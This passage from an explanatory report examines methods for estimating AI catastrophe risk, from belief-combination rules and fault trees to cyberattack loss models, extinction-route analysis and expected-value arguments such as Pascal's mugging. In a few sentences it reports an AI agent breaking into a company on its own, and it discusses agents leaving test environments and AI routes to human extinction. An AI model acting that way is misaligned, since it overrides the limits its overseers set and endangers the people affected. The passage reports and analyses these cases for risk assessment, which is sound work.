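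Combining experts' judgements is harder still. The usual method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the masses that two experts give to each pair of answers, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a well-known example of how this can fail. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure that it is concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They share only the tumour diagnosis, which has a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the Belief in a tumour becomes 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

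Lohn cites Zadeh and admits that the existing rules can give strange results. One alternative, Yager's rule, adds the contradictory mass to ignorance instead of discarding it. The tumour diagnosis would then have a Belief of 0.0001 and a Plausibility of 1, which at least shows that the doctors have not agreed on a diagnosis.

The choice of rule makes a large difference for AI too. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and all their remaining mass to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule combines these into 4.2%, lower than either. That result would make sense if each expert had separate evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely, since two independent reasons for doubt are stronger than one. But AI experts mostly read the same papers and study the same systems. When evidence is shared, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging, which here would give an answer between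 15% and 20%.

His most useful suggestion, which doesn't depend on these rules, is that officials who ask for a probability should also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show whether an expert's estimate of 5% is based mostly on evidence or on ignorance.

### Uncertainty in every step

Some forecasters split the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. The health economist Alex Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay from 2022, using six steps from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Bates surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), their average answers were

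- 97.2% that people will have strong incentives to use it for real tasks;
- 72.8% that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive;
- 62.5% that nobody will deliberately give it a catastrophic task, since Bates was studying accidents and not misuse;
- 85.1% that it will get the chance to do great damage;
- 57.0% that this will grow until it permanently disempowers almost everyone;
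- 87.2% that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Each answer assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the product, 18.7%, is the chance of the whole chain. When Bates asked the same people directly for that chance, they said 23.2% on average.

He then argued that these averages hide the most important result. He built many artificial forecasts by combining different respondents' answers for the six steps, and looked at how the resulting probabilities were spread. More than half were below 3%. His headline figure, an average that gives less weight to high values, was 1.6%.

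A shorter chain shows how this happens. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the true probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean of all eight is 12.5%, which an analyst also gets by multiplying the average of 50% for each step. But the chance is below 12.5% in seven of the eight combinations, because one unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely. Bates is right that the typical estimate for chains like this lies well below the mean.

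A decision based on expected value uses the mean estimate rather than the typical one, because the rare combination with a 72.9% chance accounts for most of the expected harm. The mean of Bates's artificial forecasts was about 9.7%, six times his headline figure of 1.6%. The company considering the $2 million safeguard would turn it down at 1.6% and buy it at 9.7%. Bates replied to critics that he did not feel strongly about which average to use, and that his real point was the spread.

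His method also treats the steps as independent. If the same hidden fact made all three steps in the table easy or all three hard, the chance of catastrophe would be either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the mean would rise from 12.5% to 36.5%. People who expect one of the steps probably tend to expect the others, as the link between high estimates for AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons suggests. Taking each step's estimate from a different person removes that connection.

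The spread still helps in deciding what to study, because if the danger is probably either very low or very high, finding out which is valuable. Bates wanted funders to spend less on research into when AGI will arrive and more on whether it will be hard to make safe, since that step best separates the low-risk cases from the high-risk ones.

### What nuclear engineers learned

Engineers have been multiplying the probabilities of steps in this way for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event-tree and fault-tree diagrams to estimate the chance of a disaster in a complex system.

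An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as a loss of cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling fails only if two pumps both fail. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. The core would then overheat once in 10 million years. Engineers can use the observed frequencies of burst pipes and pump failures to estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened.

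WASH-1400, a study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the method to two American reactors. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

Critics objected, and the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the use of fault and event trees. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticised the statistics, the treatment of failures with a common cause, and a summary that made the results look more reassuring than the analysis justified. The group added that no such tree could be complete, because nobody can prove they have thought of every possible failure. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

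Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities underestimates the risk when a common cause can disable both. If a fire in a shared bundle of cables disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the cooling fails about eleven times as often as calculated above. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems at once.

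On 28 March 1979, two months after the Commission's announcement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water leak out. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

The accident is a reason to suspect that the estimate in WASH-1400 was too low, though one accident cannot prove it. American power reactors had by then run for well under 1,000 years in total, so if a core melted only once in 20,000 years of operation, the chance of a melt by 1979 was below 5%.

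But the study had correctly found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Three Mile Island was a small leak that human error made worse. Rasmussen's team had examined reactors of other designs and had not traced this exact sequence, but a plant manager who had used the study to train her operators for small leaks would have been better prepared. After the accident, regulators used the study's method more.

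A model can rank dangers correctly even when its probabilities are wrong, for example when every estimate is ten times too low. The ranking fails when the errors differ greatly between dangers, and it omits any danger that nobody put in the model.

Jackson and colleagues explain that the method does not carry over easily to AI because it assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system could fail. A pump can fail in a limited number of ways, but a language model answers open-ended requests, and when it fails its output may hide the error. Jackson and colleagues also describe an adaptation by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that accepts less precision. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's abilities and the ways it could affect the world, and trace paths from these to harm. They then give each risk a band instead of a single number and write down their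 assumptions.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattack

Cybercrime is a good place to start building numerical models, because criminals attack often enough to leave statistics. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. For each they calculated

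expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated a baseline without useful help from AI, and then asked how much AI would change each factor. A p(doom) estimate on its own does not include such a baseline.

Their worked example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. They imagined a gang of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. The gang breaks into firms of 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, steals and encrypts their data, and hopes to collect about $100,000 from each attack.

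Nobody publishes a list of such gangs, so the team estimated their number. It assumed that the three largest ransomware suppliers had 150 partner gangs each and that five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. It then assumed that about a third of these were the right size, rounded the result to 200, and narrowed that to gangs that attack smaller companies in this way. The most likely figure was 10, with a range from 1 to 40.

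The model estimates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Once inside, the gang has a 70% chance of gaining the access rights it needs, a 65% chance of spreading to other machines and an 80% chance of locking the data. About 30% of victims then pay. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.30 ≈ 11%, before counting the attack's other steps. The model counts each step as a full success or a full failure, although a real gang might steal half of what it wanted.

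The team used two tests of hacking ability to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software faults of the kind companies pay outsiders to find. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They were asked to suppose that criminals had an AI system able to solve a certain task and all the easier ones, and to say how each factor would change. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for every combination of ten factors and five tasks, then discuss them with the others and revise them.

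This took so long that the team did it only for the ransomware example. For all nine attacks, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware example, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in losses were in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

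In the model, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses for seven of the nine attacks. The rise was largest for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs, since AI can write personal messages and gather information about recipients. No single factor explained the increases across all seven attacks. Small improvements multiply here too. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, losses would be about five times as high (1.5⁴).

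The estimated losses fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also found that the language model often replaced the long-tailed baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same, as in Bates's chain, so part of the apparent fall came from the way the language model handled uncertainty.

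The model measures harm only in dollars, although an attack on a hospital or a water plant can kill people. It includes only human attackers, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a company on its own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The team preferred kinds of attack that are already common, which excludes unprecedented ones. It also had no test of persuasion, so it used hacking puzzles as a rough substitute. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

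As with WASH-1400, the details may be more useful than the total. The language model's explanations of its estimates repeatedly included the claim that better AI would do little to help a gang get past a well-segmented network or defeat offline backups. A company can check this claim with its own engineers and adopt both defenses without believing any of the dollar figures.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges that such models are hard to test because there is little data on harm traceable to AI. It notes an exception for biological weapons, where the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of one. Thirty years without an attack, for example, would make a yearly chance of 10% hard to believe. But this limit applies only to past years, and it no longer holds if AI makes such weapons easier to build.

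### Inventing the events first

A model of ransomware can start from known crimes, but for many other dangers from AI, nobody has a list of events to assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and that a second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups would then repeat the process, each learning from the other's results.

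The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked each insurer to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the direction and speed of the wind and the area the dust would reach.

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An insurer who looks only at the past ignores the last two groups. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group, and underwriters can then include them in the expected yearly loss. A $10 billion disaster that happens once in 200 years, for example, adds $50 million.

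The Atlanta exercise was easier than this because the insurers had to estimate only the losses if the bomb went off, not how likely that was, and because scientists understand how radioactive dust spreads. An underwriter assessing an AI catastrophe would also have to estimate its frequency, and she might understand the mechanism no better than the person who invented it. The process gives her a clearly described event to think about, but no new evidence about how often it will happen.

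Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but, psychologists have found, often makes it seem more so. Carpenter and colleagues still want long, detailed scenarios, because an underwriter can ask at each point what might have stopped the disaster. They also want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should help, since people who have just invented a catastrophe are probably worse than others at judging its likelihood. They expect the process to reduce some exaggerated fears, because a vague worry may look much weaker once someone has to write out every step.

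The two groups cannot know how many catastrophes they have failed to imagine, however long they work. Their total will leave out those catastrophes, just as the fault trees left out the failures that Rasmussen's team did not think of.

Coverage is one of the problems raised at a workshop of 22 experts, on which Jackson and colleagues based their report. Others are how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to keep track of a model's assumptions, how to tell whether the model is any good, and who should update it as AI changes. Jackson and colleagues list these questions without trying to answer them. Murray, who led the work on cyberattacks, and Lohn, who proposed Belief and Plausibility, both co-wrote the report. The European Union's code of practice already asks AI companies for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement about what that is.

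### Routes to extinction without a probability

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, took possible routes to extinction one at a time and asked what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they found extinction possible but extremely difficult to cause. Nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it, and pandemics were a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on the study, still wanted stronger safety measures and better planning, but not an end to AI research. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, says in its subtitle that "a little math" shows it would not be easy.

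Some of that mathematics is simple. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to reach the survivors, including those on remote islands, or make it impossible for them to live. Analysts can work out how much a system would have to achieve without assigning probabilities to what a future system will want, and they can check their results against what is known about diseases and weapons.

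The same reasoning cannot show how likely a system is to try, or how likely people are to stop it. It also covers only the routes the researchers thought of. A catastrophe that left 800,000 people alive might still be existential in the wider sense, if they could never rebuild.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a similar approach and explicitly gives no probability of extinction. It follows a path from a first failure, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to a disaster from which people cannot recover. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI system can cause serious damage does not establish that it can cause extinction. Blocking one path also does not make people safe if others remain open.

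The paper also shows how easily mathematical notation can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. It defines a "capability–control gap" as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is people's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. Its authors, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can actually subtract one from the other. Engineers can measure smaller things that bear on the gap, such as how many minutes pass before operators notice that an agent has left its test environment, and how many more before they manage to stop it.

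## Expected value and small chances of enormous losses

Some people think preventing human extinction should come before almost everything else, even if the probability of extinction is very small and nobody can estimate it well. Their reason is that, in an expected-value calculation, a large enough loss can make up for a tiny probability.

### The size of the future

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

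Bostrom puts a number on those later generations. If the Earth supports 10⁹ people at a time for 10⁹ years, and each lives for about 100 years, the total is

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

If a policy lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), its expected benefit is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. Hardly any other policy could match that. Bostrom gets far larger totals when he includes people on other planets and minds that run on computers. As a rule of thumb, he advises anyone acting for humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

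One of Bostrom's larger calculations contains an error. He gives a future of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance and lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰, which should yield 10³⁰ lives, but the article has 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too small. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to check the figure and could not make sense of it. The conclusion is the same with either number, so it depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

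Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also values a life the same whether the person is alive today or will be born in a million years, and even if she will exist only because of what we do now. Someone who thinks it isn't bad for a person never to be born would count only the people the catastrophe killed, about eight billion today instead of 10¹⁶. Bostrom also writes that perhaps the strongest reason to judge the risk of extinction significant is that so much is at stake. High stakes are a reason to care about a small probability, but they are not evidence that the probability is high.

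### How long the benefit lasts

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives also requires that humanity, once saved, survives every other danger for a billion years. Suppose instead that a benefit is worth v a year, and that each year brings a chance r of some event that cancels it. The benefit is certain in the first year, has a probability of 1 − r in the second and (1 − r)² in the third, and so on. Its expected total is

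v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

The total is 100 years' worth of benefit if r is 1%, and 1,000 years' worth if r is 0.1%. With Bostrom's other numbers unchanged, the policy that saved 100 million lives would save about 10 lives if r were 1%, and about 100 if r were 0.1%.

People who expect humanity to remain in great danger have less reason to value surviving any one period of it. If the danger stayed at about 1% a year forever, which is roughly Hubinger's figure spread evenly, surviving one year would gain humanity only about another century on average. The benefit is astronomical only if the danger falls to almost nothing and stays there.

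Many people expect the risk to humanity to fall, and think we are passing through a "time of perils". Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), calls this plausible but highly speculative. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but much less from AI or engineered diseases. Hardly anyone a hundred years ago could have imagined the dangers that worry people most today, so later inventions may bring others.

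Tarsney examines whether the far future is too unpredictable to guide our choices, however large it may be. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on lowering the risk of human extinction. For the second option, he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. A later catastrophe could cancel those benefits by destroying humanity anyway, and so could the rise of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out.

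To estimate what $1 million achieves, Tarsney supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they would raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He deliberately chose a figure unfavourable to longtermism. The table converts his results into years of healthy life for each $1 million.

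| Yearly chance that the benefit is cancelled | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 120 | 470 billion |

If humanity stays on Earth, the total is v/r, so lowering r from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. If humanity spreads to other stars, the same change multiplies it by about 280. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so later years are worth far more than early ones, but they count only if the benefit lasts that long.

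Public health is the better choice in most of the table. Spending on preventing extinction does more good only if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year if humanity settles the stars, or below about 1 in 80 million a year if it does not.

But nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The benefit then lasts either 100 or 1,000 years, for an average of 550. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.55% and a duration of only about 180 years. As with Bates's chain of steps, the mean depends mostly on the most extreme possibility.

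Tarsney puts the chance that humanity will settle the stars at one in a thousand at least, and the chance that r would then be 0.0001% or less at another one in a thousand. The chance of both is one in a million. Multiplying that by 470 billion gives an expected 470,000 years of healthy life, 47 times as much as public health would provide. So the money does more expected good when spent on preventing extinction, but only because of a one-in-a-million scenario in which it would have a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference.

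The scenarios' probabilities are guesses too. A reviewer suggested to Tarsney that the chance of some of the more ambitious kinds of space settlement might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that the evidence does not settle the question. He concludes that longtermism passes his test if we are willing to act on minuscule chances of enormous benefits, and that there are reasonable grounds to doubt that we should.

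### Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that it is rational to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite cost. In Pascal's mugging, a related thought experiment, the reward is finite. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises his offer until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet, even though Pascal still thinks he is very unlikely to be paid. Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009, although his own argument about future generations has a similar form.

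If an official always followed expected values, anyone could take over her budget by describing a large enough disaster. She might answer that a bigger promise is harder to believe. If the mugger becomes ten times less credible whenever he offers ten times as much, raising the offer gains him nothing. But the expected-value rule does not guarantee that credibility falls that fast. Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future also differ from the mugger's offer because they rest on physics and astronomy rather than on trust in a stranger.

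Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some larger finite value V such that a gamble giving V with that probability, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, includes losses in the definition, so that for every bad outcome there is a tiny chance of a worse disaster that we should be more anxious to avoid.

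Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000. She can buy mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or pay for research that will almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many happy minds to exist in the distant future. According to expected value theory, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the nets would save a billion lives.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

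One remedy is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this idea in 2019 and traced it to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton points out that people live only once. A person who takes a one-in-a-million bet a thousand times in her life still has only about a 0.1% chance of ever winning. This weakens a common argument for maximising expected value, which is that gains and losses average out over many bets.

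Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so if they all maximise expected value, their long shots will succeed often enough. This is a good reply when the long shots are separate, as when thousands of laboratories each look for a different cure. It is weaker for extinction, because everyone who works to prevent it is betting on the same outcome, humanity's survival.

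One problem with ignoring risks below some probability is deciding where to put the cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which would mean ignoring the 1-in-14,000 chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. With a cut-off of 1 in 20,000, we would have to take the eruption seriously, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either number.

The result of ignoring outcomes below a probability cut-off also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable cut-off, so someone who listed them separately would have to ignore the whole offer. An analyst could likewise ignore a 1% chance of extinction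 by splitting it into a thousand scenarios with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each.

Splitting a danger over time has the same effect. Suppose a laboratory's work has a 1 in 100,000 chance each week of starting a pandemic. Under Buffon's cut-off, its director could ignore the danger every week, even though the chance over ten years is about 1 in 200.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version of the rule, in which people rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two ends of the list, up to a chosen probability. The result then doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides the outcomes. But because extinction is always at the bad end of the list, the choice of cut-off matters even more. Someone who ignored the worst 1% of outcomes would disregard the risk of extinction entirely if they accepted the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, but not if they accepted the median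 AI expert's 3%.

### Why every alternative has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas also show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers more exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Each exchange seems well worth making, but after 50,000 of them the man has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and he dies that night without getting any extra years.

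Anyone who judges such gambles must choose one of three unattractive options. She can accept the whole series, which commits her to fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. She can refuse some exchange no matter how much the devil adds to the reward, which they call timidity. Or she can agree that each exchange is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

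Timidity can conflict with common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer offers to modify it so that, if it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving only 999. Nearly everyone would accept. Her next change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, and each later change would again multiply the larger number by ten and reduce the smaller by one. After a thousand changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person must sometimes prefer the original machine to the final one, however many people the final one would save. That person must therefore refuse at least one of the changes, even though each would, if the machine works, almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer.

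Putting an upper limit on how good the world can be can also make people timid, because further gains near the limit then count for very little. Beckstead and Thomas object that relieving poverty on Earth might then be nearly worthless if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad choice, and adds that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people neglect probabilities of about 1%, which are far higher than those in Pascal's mugging. They are a reason not to dismiss a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe as negligible, but they only weakly support acting on a chance of 10⁻²⁰.

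Everyone in the story of the devil's tickets knows the exact probabilities, but in practice a donor cannot tell whether her gift changes the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻¹⁷. Even if she accepts fanaticism in principle, she cannot do the calculation it requires.

### The dismal theorem

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found that expected losses can be enormous even without counting trillions of future people. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate will respond to carbon dioxide, so an analyst cannot rule out extreme warming. The probabilities she assigns then have a fat tail, meaning they fall only slowly as outcomes get worse.

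Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. Suppose its value quadruples each time income halves, and that a disaster that halves everyone's income twice is half as likely as one that halves it once, and so on for each further halving. Each further halving then adds 4 × ½ = 2 times as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the previous one did, so the sum grows without limit. If each further halving were a tenth as likely as the one before, it would add 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 times as much, and the sum would be finite. In the first case, people today should be willing to give up almost everything they have to pass a little on to the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

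The climate economist William Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. He doubted the second condition, because people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards, which they would not do if they saw death as an infinite loss. By the same reasoning, people would also have to spend without limit on every other danger that might end civilisation, which is impossible.

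Nordhaus was right that no government should act on an infinite sum, and Weitzman did not recommend doing so. Weitzman's practical point was that once an analyst puts a limit on the worst possible loss, her answer may depend more on that limit than on anything she has measured. For AI, she might set the limit at the eight billion people now alive or at Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. The second figure is more than a million times the first, and she cannot choose between them by experiment.

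### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows whether her policy makes things better or worse. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that we usually have no idea. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This seems clearly good, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes who meets whom, and so who is born, for the rest of history, and these unforeseen effects may be much larger than the intended ones.

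Hilary Greaves answered part of this worry in 2016 by separating simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, you have no reason to think one act more likely than another to cause a given unforeseen effect, so the possibilities cancel and you can decide by the benefit you foresee. For example, helping an old man across the road may delay a few cars and lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but walking past him could also lead to one.

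Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons for and against an action, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. Her method may prevent accidents. It may also make the systems more useful, attract investment and leave less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. She cannot assume that these effects cancel out, because each has its own causes and they may differ greatly in size.

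When the stakes are high, a small change of opinion can reverse the decision. Suppose a researcher is 51% confident that her method will lower the probability of extinction by some amount, and 49% confident that it will raise it by the same amount. The method's expected effect is good, and multiplying that effect by 10¹⁶ lives makes the benefit look enormous. If she swaps the two percentages, the expected harm looks just as large. Hardly anyone could justify 51% rather than 49% on such a question.

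Ordinary charity faces the same difficulty. Bostrom writes that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. If he is right, a person who counts all future generations cannot escape cluelessness by giving to a malaria charity, because she doesn't know whether a larger population would make extinction more or less likely. She can avoid some of it by giving less weight to the far future, but then she also gives up the astronomical benefits.

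### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's wager

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating AI risk as a Pascal's wager. They write that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it should be everyone's top priority all the time. They add that even if we count only people alive today, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that threatens billions of them would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development.

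The comparison fits the argument from all future lives, because that argument works with almost any probability above zero, but it does not fit the calculation about people now alive. A one per cent chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, and this calculation involves neither an infinite loss nor a minuscule probability. It has the same form as the company's decision about the $2 million safeguard.

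Most published estimates of the probability are not tiny either. They range from the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction to the 25% or more that a quarter of AI researchers gave for extinction or extreme disempowerment. No airline would fly an aircraft with a 0.38% chance of crashing. Someone who rejects fanaticism and ignores every chance below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would still have to take these estimates seriously if she believed them.

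Whether the minister should believe these estimates is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that nobody has validated them. That objection is about evidence, and it would apply equally to an unsupported estimate of 50%. If the evidence justified a probability of only one in a billion, a minister who acted on 5% would be mistaken about the probability, not betting on a minuscule one. She could avoid relying on the estimate by asking how high the probability would need to be for a measure to be worth its cost.

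The comparison with Pascal becomes more apt when we ask how much one action changes the probability, because the change may be tiny even if the danger is large. Tarsney's cautious estimate was that $1 million would lower the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also cites an estimate that $100 billion could lower it by one percentage point, an average of 10⁻⁷ for each $1 million. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill the eight billion people now alive, $1 million would save 800 of them in expectation at the higher figure and 0.00016 at the lower. The same money spent on vitamin A supplements for children would save about 333, by the estimate Tarsney uses. The donor's choice therefore depends on a probability for which plausible estimates differ by a factor of five million, even if she ignores future generations.

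A contribution can be worth making even if it is tiny. If a million people together lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, each contributes only about 10⁻⁸ on average, but together they save 80 million people in expectation. If each of them ignored such a small change, they would lose the whole benefit, as the laboratory director did when she ignored the risk every week. Voters are in the same position when they decide whether to vote.

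Governments can make larger changes to the risk. If a law lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%, it would save eight million people in expectation, and supporting it would not require Pascal's reasoning. But it is hard to know whether a law would have this effect. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would make extinction more likely, the high stakes are a reason to oppose a law that restricts it.

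## Choosing when no probability is agreed

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, and people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts his p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of the AI company AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Officials cannot wait for agreement, because leaving AI alone in the meantime is also a decision. Some writers have tried to draw a conclusion from not knowing the probability.

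### What follows from not knowing

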